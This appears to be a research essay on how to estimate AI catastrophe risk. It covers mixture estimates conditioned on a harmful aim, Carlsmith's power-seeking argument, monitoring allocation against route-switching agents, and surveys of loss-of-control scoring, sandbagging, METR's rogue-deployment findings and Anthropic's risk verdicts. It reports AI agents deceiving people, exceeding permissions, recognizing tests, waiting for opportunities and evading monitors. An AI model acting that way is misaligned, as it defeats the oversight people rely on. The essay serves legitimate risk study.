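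None of these studies can show whether judgment improves estimates of unprecedented catastrophes, because each compares predictions with outcomes that people could observe many times, or at least stage in a simulator. If a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, even 10,000 service-years without one would be only weak evidence that a modifier of 0.3 was correct. The 100 service-years in the reviewer's case were weak evidence for the same reason.

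The simulator studies provide one indirect reason for caution. Analysts underestimated some failures most when misleading instruments or an unfamiliar sequence of events made the usual procedures hard to follow, and an unprecedented AI catastrophe would probably also involve something that assessors hadn't expected. But this is an argument by analogy, and it applies to the base estimate as well. Overrides made offender scores worse, but those scores were backed by thousands of outcomes before anyone overrode them. A base estimate for an event that has never happened has no record of accuracy, so the evidence from offender scores doesn't show that an unadjusted catastrophe estimate is better than an adjusted one.

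## Alignment as a conditional probability

An analyst can express an alignment judgment as a set of probabilities rather than as a modifier. The analyst defines the states that the judgment is about, gives each state a probability, and estimates the chance of harm in each. The analyst then multiplies each chance of harm by the probability of its state and adds the results to get a mixture estimate of the overall chance of harm.

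For the agent service, let H stand for "the model has a harmful aim", meaning a goal that its developers didn't intend and that would lead it to do serious damage if it could. Then

P(incident) = P(not H) × P(incident | not H) + P(H) × P(incident | H).

Suppose that by "good" the reviewer means 97% confidence that the model has no harmful aim. In that state the service has a 0.2% chance of a serious incident in a year, mostly through stolen passwords and software faults. If the model does have a harmful aim, the chance is 30%. The total is

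0.97 × 0.2% + 0.03 × 30% = 0.194% + 0.9% ≈ 1.1%,

for an expected loss of about $11 million a year. The company's multiplier of 0.3 gave 0.3% and $3 million. About 82% of the risk comes from the state that the reviewer considers only 3% likely, because an incident is 150 times as likely in that state.

### When "good" lowers the estimate

The rating should lower the estimate only if it implies a smaller chance of a harmful aim than the analysts assumed before the review. With these two incident rates, their original 1% estimate corresponds to a 2.7% chance of a harmful aim. A reviewer who rates the agent "good" but puts that chance at 3% therefore considers it slightly more dangerous than the analysts did.

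If the analysts had started with a 10% chance of a harmful aim, their base estimate would have been 3.2%. The same review would then have cut the estimate to 1.1%, a modifier of 0.34. This is close to the number in the company's table only by coincidence.

To get from 1% to 0.3%, the reviewer would need to be about 99.7% confident that the model has no harmful aim. The evidence behind the rating would need to be about eight times as likely for a model without a harmful aim as for a model with one.

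### Ten deployments of one model

Suppose ten companies use the same model. If the model has a harmful aim, it has that aim at all ten, so the ten risks have a common cause. The table compares this case with ten unrelated services that each have a 1.1% chance of an incident.

| Over one year | Ten deployments of one model | Ten unrelated services |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of incidents | 0.11 | 0.11 |
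| Chance of one or more | 4.8% | 10.4% |
| Chance of three or more | 1.9% | 0.015% |

Sharing a model makes a year with any incidents less likely, but it makes a year with three or more incidents over 100 times as likely. The shared model has a 3% chance of having a harmful aim, and if it does, the chance of at least three incidents is 62%, which gives an overall chance of 1.9%. An insurer that could pay for two incidents but not three would care far more about this than about the average. If it multiplied each company's 1% risk by 0.3 and treated the services as unrelated, it would estimate the chance of three or more incidents at about one in 300,000.

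The 1.9% figure is based on the assumption that nobody reacts in time. If the first incident led all ten companies to switch the model off, the second and third might never happen. Companies that expect incidents to arrive slowly and visibly could reasonably use a lower figure.

### What a quiet year shows

A mixture estimate also determines how much the company should learn from experience. An incident-free year is more likely if the model has no harmful aim, so it raises the probability that the model has none, while an incident lowers it.

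| Record so far | Chance of a harmful aim | Chance of an incident next year, per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 1.1% |
| One deployment, one year, no incident | 2.1% | 0.83% |
| Ten deployments, one year, no incidents | 0.09% | 0.23% |
| One deployment, one year, one incident | 82% | 25% |

A fixed modifier would give the analyst no rule for any of these changes. But the third row understates the risk if a model with a harmful aim might wait to act on it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that a misaligned system with long-term objectives could behave well long after deployment because acting openly isn't yet worth the risk of detection.

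Suppose the 3% consists of 1.5% for a model that acts whenever it can and 1.5% for a model that is waiting for a better opportunity. After an incident-free year at all ten companies, the chance that the model acts whenever it can is close to zero, but the chance that it is waiting has risen slightly, to 1.6%. More quiet years would hardly change this figure. The company would learn more by testing what the model does with an apparently good opportunity, provided the model couldn't tell it was a test.

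### Doubt about the analysis

The formula that Ord and colleagues used for doubt about an analysis is a mixture estimate too. Its two states are that the argument behind the estimate is sound and that it is flawed. To make the chance of a flaw easier to judge, they divided an argument into its background theory (T), the model built from that theory (M) and the calculations (C):

P(sound) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

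Each part has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

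Such errors are more likely in long arguments. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, physicists put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculated that even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw, far above the physicists' limit. After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected limit was below one in a trillion, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

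*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure for the Large Hadron Collider. In spoken remarks, one of the physicists who had analysed its safety put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is one chance in 10,000 that the argument is flawed, and one in a million of disaster if it is, the total is 10⁻¹⁰. The calculated figure then has no practical effect on the total.

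Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. In their earlier example, doubt raised a report's estimate from one in a billion to about one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure is right, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in 10 million.

Additional arguments help if they can fail separately. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments against danger from black holes. They should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. If they could lose their charge, the survival of dense stars would still rule out fast-growing ones. Someone worried about black holes from the collider has to explain how all three arguments could be wrong.

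Very confident alignment judgments are open to the same doubt. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a harmful aim at 0.01%. There is also a 5% chance that the agent recognized the tests and misled the reviewer, and in that case the chance of a harmful aim is 3%. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 3% ≈ 0.16%, about 16 times the reviewer's estimate.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used conditional probabilities to estimate the risk that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

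| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
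| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Alignment enters this calculation mainly through the third premise. A critic who thinks alignment will be easier can replace that premise's 40% with 20%, which halves the result if the other probabilities stay the same. But the fourth and fifth probabilities should probably fall too, because if alignment is easier than Carlsmith thought, developers may also find it easier to correct systems that misbehave.

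Carlsmith had little confidence in the numbers. Using low and high values for every premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". The product is also a lower limit, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

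### Do long chains push estimates down?

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy in response to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

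Yudkowsky identified three faults in estimates that multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Forecasters don't update enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so every stage they add lowers the product.

Soares applied this criticism to Carlsmith's 5% estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will choose probabilities near a half, so multiplying n stages will give about 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six stages would give 1.6% and three would give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

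Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. The match is weak evidence against the charge, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the versions consistent. Soares's estimate fell from 77% with three premises to about 69% with six. But on the same three premises, Carlsmith got about 5% and Soares got 77%, so most of their disagreement must come from what they believe about AI.

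In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman defended staged estimates in general. Businesses use them to predict how many people will complete each step toward a purchase, with fairly good results. Kaufman also wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. That is fair, since one surprising election can't show that a method is biased. But nobody can count outcomes for Carlsmith's premises the way a business counts how many people complete each step.

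Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery, then encounter a shark and be struck by lightning, deserves a very low probability. If a hidden factor links several premises, a good argument should include that factor as a separate premise.

A mixture estimate is one way to do this. Suppose a disaster needs three failures, and analysts are unsure whether the institutions that could prevent them are competent. If they are, each failure has a 20% chance. If they aren't, each has an 80% chance. The two possibilities are equally likely, so each failure has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying three of these gives 12.5%. The right answer is

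0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 26%.

A forecaster could also get 26% from a chain, but only by raising the probabilities to 68% for the second failure and 76% for the third, since each failure is evidence that the institutions are incompetent. People find it hard to update that much on something they have only imagined, so it is easier to ask about the institutions directly.

Soares also suggested writing survival as a chain. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If the probabilities in this chain are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith found this helpful but doubted that all three conditions were necessary. Comparing the two chains is still useful, because if a forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe and survival add up to much less than 100%, at least one chain omits some routes to its outcome.

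An analyst can inflate a mixture estimate, deliberately or not, by adding harmful states, just as adding stages can lower a multi-stage estimate. Listing ten harmful states and cautiously giving each a 1% probability puts the total at 10%, a figure the analyst may never have believed.

### Is "aligned" a yes-or-no state?

The agent example assumes that a model either has a harmful aim or doesn't, but real systems could fall anywhere in between. Carlsmith avoids part of the problem by asking whether a system would seek power in unintended ways on the inputs it receives in use. The answer depends on the system's capabilities and circumstances as well as its objectives. A model could therefore be safe while it drafts emails and unsafe once it can move money, even if its aims stay the same.

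The company should define its states for a particular service, set of permissions and period, and it can use more than two states. It might add one, with a 7% probability, in which the agent has no harmful aim but breaks rules when a task is difficult, and give that state a 3% chance of an incident. If the original no-harmful-aim state falls to 90% and the other original state is unchanged at 3%, the total chance of an incident is 0.18% + 0.21% + 0.9% ≈ 1.3%. The extra state changes the estimate only modestly, though it might suggest different safeguards.

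The definition also has to be separate from the outcome. If "harmful aim" just means whatever leads to incidents, the probability of an incident given a harmful aim is 100% by definition, and the 3% just restates the risk. Evidence about the model's aims, such as signs that it conceals its actions, must be able to raise or lower the probability of a harmful aim before any incident happens.

### Where the 3% comes from

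The 3% chance of a harmful aim has to come from experts, because nobody has a set of agents with known aims from which to calculate it. The methods for testing experts help only a little, because the company may never learn which answer was right. The yearly risk also depends heavily on this number. It is 0.5% if the chance is 1%, and 3.2% if the chance is 10%.

This uncertainty is no reason to prefer the multiplier, because the 0.3 implicitly depends on the same guess. The company can't avoid the guess by waiting either, because doing nothing is also a choice, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out. Carlsmith preferred rough numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because numbers make disagreement more productive.

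One objection to letting an unlikely state dominate the estimate is known as Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone who can imagine a large enough loss could rule out almost any action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny, and so is the 3%. For arbitrary fears, Ord and colleagues reply that opposite fears cancel out. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to. An analyst who adds a harmful state therefore needs some reason to think that deploying the agent makes the harm more likely.

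### Agents that respond to safeguards

The 30% is harder to justify than the 3% because it may change in response to what the company does. Counterterrorism analysts have the same problem. Several US methods for protecting infrastructure calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the loss. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argued that such formulas can misdirect spending, partly because they ignore correlations among the terms.

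For example, suppose guards protect building A perfectly on half of all days and are absent on the rest. Attackers watch the building and come only when the guards are absent, with a 20% chance on each such day. The average threat is 10% and the average vulnerability is 50%, so the formula gives a 5% chance of a successful attack per day. The true figure is 10%, because every attack comes on a day when it will succeed. Building B has a constant 10% threat and 70% vulnerability, so its chance of a successful attack is 7% per day. If a successful attack would cause the same loss at either building, the formula wrongly ranks B as the greater risk.

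Cox and colleagues proposed a different calculation, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense, then chooses the defense that leads to the least harm.

The agent company could do the same for the case where its model has a harmful aim. Suppose the agent can cause an incident through payments or through customer files. The company can put all its monitoring on payments, which cuts the chance of an incident there by 90%, or split the monitoring between the two, which halves the chance of an incident through each.

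| Monitoring | Chance through payments | Chance through files | If the agent always uses payments | If the agent picks the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| All on payments | 3% | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Split between both | 15% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

An analyst who treats the agent's behavior as fixed would put all the monitoring on payments and expect a total yearly risk of 0.28%. If the agent switches routes, the actual risk is 0.79%, and splitting the monitoring would have reduced it to 0.64%.

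This calculation assumes that the agent knows where the monitoring is and can tell which route is better. If the company can keep the monitoring secret, the agent's choice will be less effective. The company also has to guess what the agent wants, which may be harder than guessing what a terrorist wants. It doesn't need to model the other state this way, because software faults and honest mistakes, unlike thieves, don't look for the weakest point. An ordinary failure rate is adequate for them. A mixture estimate, unlike a single multiplier for the whole service, can use a fixed rate in one state and a predicted response in the other.

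### Bayesian networks

The mixture estimate for ten deployments is a small Bayesian network. It has one node for whether the model has a harmful aim, with an arrow to each of ten incident nodes. Analysts can add nodes for monitoring, access and test results, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When they enter new evidence at one node, the network updates the probabilities at the others.

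Suppose a model has a 3% chance of having a harmful aim before any testing. As in the earlier example with ten tests, suppose also that one in five models with such an aim recognizes tests, and that the others almost never pass all ten. If the model passes all ten, the chance that it has a harmful aim falls to 0.6%. With a 30% chance of an incident if it does have one, the total yearly risk would be 0.38%.

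But the harmful models that pass the tests are not typical of harmful models, because nearly all of them recognize tests. If that skill also helps them avoid monitoring, their chance of causing an incident might be 60%, compared with 22.5% for harmful models that don't recognize tests, which keeps the original average at 30%. The total risk after ten passes is then 0.57%. This is still lower than before the tests, but the drop is smaller than the analyst would calculate by updating only the chance of a harmful aim and keeping the 30% fixed. Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for modeling such links in cyberattacks, since a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection.

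Networks also help analysts distinguish observing something from causing it. If companies restrict half of the agents with harmful aims and a tenth of the rest, learning that a company has restricted an agent raises the chance that the agent has a harmful aim from 3% to 13%. Restricting an agent chosen at random leaves that chance at 3% and reduces the damage the agent can do. An analyst who looked only at incident records might find more incidents among restricted agents and wrongly conclude that restrictions are dangerous.

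A standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, which is a problem when an agent responds to monitoring and the company then changes the monitoring in response. Analysts can avoid the loop by giving each month its own set of nodes, so that the agent's behavior in March affects the monitoring in April, but this adds many more uncertain quantities. Jackson and colleagues mention another option, agent-based models, which simulate how each party acts and reacts.

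Analysts who can't agree on one network can build several and take a weighted average of the results. This is another mixture estimate, in which each state is a different model being right. Weather forecasters set the weights by checking how well each model has predicted. Nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, so the weights would be judgments too. The models may still lead to the same decision. In the monitoring example, analysts who put the chance of a harmful aim at 1%, 3% or 10% would get very different totals, but if they all expected the agent to pick the better route, they would all choose to split the monitoring.

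## Alignment and company safety in frontier AI risk estimates

People who assess frontier AI, the most capable current models, seldom build networks like these. One research group has used an alignment score as a multiplier in a risk index. Others estimate losses or probabilities without a separate term for alignment, and AI companies and their outside evaluators mostly state their final judgments in words.

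### Multiplying motive, capability and evasion

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, made the most direct attempt. By loss of control they mean that an AI system operates beyond effective human control and people may be unable to regain it. They started from theories of crime in which harm happens when someone has a motive and the ability to act, and nobody is in a position to stop them. Their formula is

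score = M × C × E,

where M is misaligned motive, C is harmful capability and E is evasion of monitoring. Each factor is an average of several aspects, and 29 tasks supply the scores, all between 0 and 1.

| Factor | Aspects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favoring AI over people, sycophancy | 10 |
| Harmful capability | Autonomy, cyberattack skills, knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear hazards | 8 |
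| Evasion of monitoring | Awareness of its situation, hiding abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage | 11 |

The 13 models in the study, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but none of today's strongest, scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

Multiplying the factors makes sense as a rough picture, because a model should score close to zero if it lacks either harmful motives or the capability to act on them. But each factor is an average, so low scores can offset a high one. A model that scores 0.9 for power-seeking and zero on the other four motives has a motive score of 0.18, slightly lower than a model that scores 0.2 on all five. If one strong motive is enough to cause harm, the first model should score higher.

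The factors also lack a true zero, which multiplication requires. One motive task offers the model a choice between an AI and an equally competent human, and measures how often it picks the AI. A model with no preference, choosing at random, would score 0.5. Another task gives the model ambiguous requests and measures how often it asks what the user meant. Asking counts as curiosity, and therefore as a misaligned motive, although most users would consider it good service. Going from never asking to always asking adds 0.1 to the motive score. If that score would otherwise be 0.3, always asking raises the loss-of-control score by a third.

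Small shifts like these can change which model looks worse. Suppose two models have the same capability. The first scores 0.30 for motive and 0.40 for evasion, and the second scores 0.40 and 0.29. The first has the higher product, 0.120 against 0.116. If we subtract 0.05 from each motive score, the amount a coin-tosser would get from the choice between AI and human, the products become 0.100 and 0.102, and the second model looks worse.

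### How well the score predicts

To test the score, Huang and colleagues ran the models through 400 simulated cases in which an AI agent had tools, a task, and an opportunity to do something seriously harmful. The cases came from 20 scenarios in four areas: agents extending their own abilities without permission, attacking competing programs, pursuing hidden goals, and recruiting other agents to get around restrictions. A case counted as a failure only if the agent did the harmful thing and a monitor didn't catch it.

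Across the 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with the average failure rate. Within the four areas, where each data point was one model in one scenario, the correlations were 0.51, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.64. Some of that drop is probably noise, because each scenario had only 20 cases, while a model's overall average used all 400. With 20 cases, a true failure rate of 30% could easily come out at 20% or 40%. The 0.84 is also imprecise, because 13 models give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the 13 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the score.

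This is a better record than most scores in this field have. AIVSS, the scoring system for AI agents, for example, has not been tested this way. But the correlation is still between one set of tests and another. Huang and colleagues built each scenario by combining one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same 13 aspects that make up the score. Some of the component tasks also resemble small versions of the outcome. One measures how often a monitor accepts a model's false explanation of its actions, and another measures how often a model completes a risky task while interfering with the monitor. It is unsurprising that such tests predict failure in longer versions, but the result is useful because the short tests are cheaper to run.

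The failures also may not reflect a model's own aims. In at least one published example, the agent is instructed to carry out the forbidden act. A perfectly obedient model with no goals of its own would fail that case, and a model that ignored its operator might pass. Refusing harmful instructions matters a great deal for safety, but it isn't the same as having the aims developers intended.

The failure rates also depend on the monitor, which was GPT-4.1, a much older model than some of the models it monitored. A second copy of GPT-4.1 judged whether the harmful act had taken place. If GPT-4.1 tends to overlook a certain kind of harm, both the monitor and the judge could miss it.

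The score can't be read as a probability. The highest score in the study was 0.17, but one model, Qwen3.5-27B, failed 32% of the cases. Even the 32% applies only to those scenarios with that monitor, and the study doesn't connect it to how often such situations arise in real use. If the agent company's model scored 0.06 and a rival's scored 0.12, the company couldn't conclude that its expected loss was half as large.

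### Would a sum have done as well?

Huang and colleagues say that capability alone can't explain the differences in risk. They point to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have similar capability scores but quite different failure rates. The example is good, but they don't report how closely capability alone correlates with failure, so a reader can't tell how much the other two factors add. They also don't report a comparison with a score that adds the factors.

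Adding the factors instead of multiplying them would probably have predicted failures almost as well. If two factors each take the values 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, in every combination, their product and their sum have a correlation of 0.99. The two rules are nearly the same over such a narrow range, and researchers can't distinguish them with only 13 models. Evidence that the score predicts failures therefore doesn't show that motive, capability and evasion multiply. To test that, researchers would need models that are close to zero on one factor and high on the others.

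They could also have measured the terms directly. By their own definition of failure,

P(failure) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × P(evasion | success).

All three probabilities have a clear meaning in the simulated cases, and a researcher could estimate them from the logs. The published score instead uses averages from other tasks in their place. A researcher could also use the second and third terms to work out how much a safeguard has to improve, which isn't possible with an average of five kinds of evasion.

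One part of the study comes close to measuring a modifier for alignment. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 1,000 examples for each of its three worst motives, and the failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, a factor of 0.78. Training on all five motives lowered the rate equally but damaged the model's general abilities more. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion the original model was best at lowered the failure rate from 32% to 30%, a factor of 0.94. Combining the targeted training with the better-informed monitor lowered it to 22%. Multiplying the original rate by both factors would predict 23%, as would subtracting both reductions from it.

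The 0.78 applies to one model, one kind of training and one set of simulations. But it comes from running the same model through the same cases before and after a change in its alignment, and the agent company's 0.3 lacks evidence of this kind.

### Risk models in dollars

The six-step method that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, produces an estimate in real units. The analyst chooses scenarios, breaks each one into steps, estimates the risk without AI, and picks benchmarks that measure the relevant AI abilities. Experts then estimate how those abilities change each step, and a computer combines the results. For cyberattacks, the basic formula is

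annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success.

Suppose that 50 criminal groups each try a certain attack four times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $2 million of damage per success. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI assistance raises the numbers to 60 groups, six attempts, 8% and $2.5 million, the expected loss is $72 million. This 3.6-fold increase is the product of the increases in the four inputs, so someone who doubts it can say which input they think is wrong.

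To get the factors, the researchers ask experts how likely an attacker is to succeed at a given step using a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones. The experts answer for about five levels of difficulty. For a new model, the analyst can then look up its benchmark score and read off the estimate without convening the experts again.

This risk model has no term for alignment because the motive comes from a criminal who uses the AI as a tool. Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for loss of control as well, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control would need a different starting point, because its baseline risk in a world without AI is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. The first term would have to be how often a model begins a harmful sequence of actions by itself, and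 a judgment about the model's alignment would belong in that term.

Alignment can also affect the cyberattack model indirectly, by casting doubt on the benchmark scores behind its estimates. A misaligned AI might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues point out that this would make every benchmark-based term too low at once. They expect that sandbagging would matter more than any other parameter if analysts included it explicitly. In the example, suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is hiding abilities that would raise the annual loss to $1 billion. The expected loss is then 0.95 × $72 million + 0.05 × $1 billion, or about $118 million, which is nearly two-thirds higher than the original $72 million.

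The published checks on the method are modest. In one, the researchers secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. That result is reassuring about gross errors, but the check involved only one expert. The researchers also compared a language model's estimates with those of two groups of human experts, and the trends in the model's estimates closely matched those of only one group.

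The models' predictions may provide a better test. One of SaferAI's models implies that once AI systems can solve nearly all of a particular hacking benchmark, each criminal group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks of a certain type. Murray and colleagues think the increase would be large enough for security firms to notice. If it doesn't happen, they will know that something in the model is wrong. The cause of any change in attacks could still be hard to identify, because AI abilities and criminals' methods are changing at the same time.

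The method does not estimate total risk. Combining the standard categories of attacker, target and attack would produce 560 scenarios, and the researchers have the resources to study only a few in detail. They warn that the method probably underestimates losses when a few events are enormous, and that it leaves out some links between terms. For example, more criminals will attempt an attack that usually works, but the model estimates the number of attackers and the chance of success separately.

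### Wide bands and written scenarios

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, chose breadth over precision. Their method, PRA for AI, takes an assessor through a long list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and points of contact with the world, and through the parts of society it could harm. For each path from the system to a harm, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues quote the suggested formula for likelihood:

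P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused).

This method treats alignment as a source of hazards. For example, it lists strategic deception as a hazard, and the assessor has to estimate how likely it is to lead to harm. An assessor who thinks the system might misuse an ability on its own initiative can include that judgment in the second term of the formula. The formula does not require a general alignment rating to scale the whole result.

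Wisakanto and colleagues also separate hazards of incompetence, in which a system fails at something people want it to do, from hazards of competence, in which it succeeds at something unwanted. They expect hazards of competence to do more damage. An assessor who scores the two separately can lower the estimate for incompetence and raise the one for competence as a system becomes more capable. Assessors can't do this with the factors used in human reliability analysis.

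With bands this wide, a modifier like 0.3 is close to meaningless. It is about half the width of a band on a log scale, so it would move an estimate into the next band down only about half the time, depending on where in the band the estimate started. Wisakanto and colleagues would probably accept this, since they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

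A third group has worked on the list of scenarios. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that the main problem with frontier AI is that nobody has imagined many of the things that could go wrong, so nobody can assign them probabilities. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism by asking insurers to estimate their losses from an attack in Atlanta, specified down to the street corner and wind speed.

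Their starting point is a standard insurance formula. If N is the number of catastrophes in a period and each one causes a loss Z, the total loss is

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

When the size of a loss doesn't depend on how often losses happen, the average of this total is the familiar expected loss.

Neither quantity in this formula measures alignment, but a scenario can involve a misaligned system, and the underwriter then has to decide how likely that is. The proposal therefore moves the alignment judgment to someone whose job is pricing losses. A writer who has spent weeks on a scenario is likely to find it plausible, and Carpenter and colleagues find it valuable to keep the scenario writers and underwriters independent. A reviewer shouldn't see the base estimate for much the same reason.

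Detailed scenarios give underwriters something definite to estimate, and Carpenter and colleagues think the detail will restrain excessive pessimism, because a vague fear may look less likely once somebody has to spell out each step. But every added detail makes a scenario less probable, even though vivid detail can make it seem more probable to readers. Scenarios can also overlap. If the writers produce five versions of the same accident and the underwriters give each a 0.5% chance, the total is 2.5% for what may be a single 0.5% risk.

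### Means, motive and opportunity

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used almost the same three factors as Huang and colleagues but didn't multiply them. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored these models. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

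METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the evidence, organized by means, motive and opportunity. On means, agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to seem to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took an egregious step to gain long-term power. On opportunity, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read much of a model's reasoning.

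METR concluded, without giving a probability, that agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments" but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The second claim is stronger because it needs only one factor to be missing. If agents can't protect a large deployment from a determined shutdown, their motive hardly matters. The first claim depends on what "plausibly" means, which a reader could take as 5% or 50%.

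METR and Huang et al. disagree about what counts as evidence of motive. METR put little weight on tests designed to measure harmful tendencies and relied more on actual incidents, the incentives that training creates, and what companies found when they tried to provoke bad behavior. All ten of Huang et al.'s motive tasks are tests of the kind METR discounted, and they use questions and dialogue rather than work with tools. Incidents have the advantage of not being staged, but they are known only if someone notices and reports them, whereas researchers can give the same test to every model. Motive scores based on these two kinds of evidence could easily rank models differently.

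METR disclosed that any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information. Companies could also redact whatever they liked, although METR promised to flag redactions that mattered to its conclusions. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly supported nor very relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. An analyst using the findings as data would have to allow for the possibility that the worst cases are missing.

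METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so a finding about agents in March 2026 is a poor base estimate for agents in December.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic publishes its own assessments of the risk that its models are misaligned. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered models in use in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes the alignment assessment as one of several claims in its argument about sabotage, along with the company's experience with earlier models and the incentives in its training. In April, Anthropic assessed its Mythos Preview model and disclosed errors it had found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company last changed its verdict in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to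 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

| Date | Models | Verdict on misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "very low" |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | "low" |

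None of these verdicts comes with a probability, but they do show the direction of change. "Higher than for previous models" is an ordinal comparison, and the move from "very low" to "low" shows an increase. However, an insurer or regulator can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or by a factor of ten.

A correction in June shows how little depends on the wording of a qualitative risk verdict. Anthropic (2026) had published a system card, a document describing a new model and its test results, that rated alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. The company changed the summary to "very low". If the verdict had been a number used in other calculations, the inconsistency would have produced two different answers, and someone would probably have noticed before publication. In August, Anthropic adopted "low" as its actual view.

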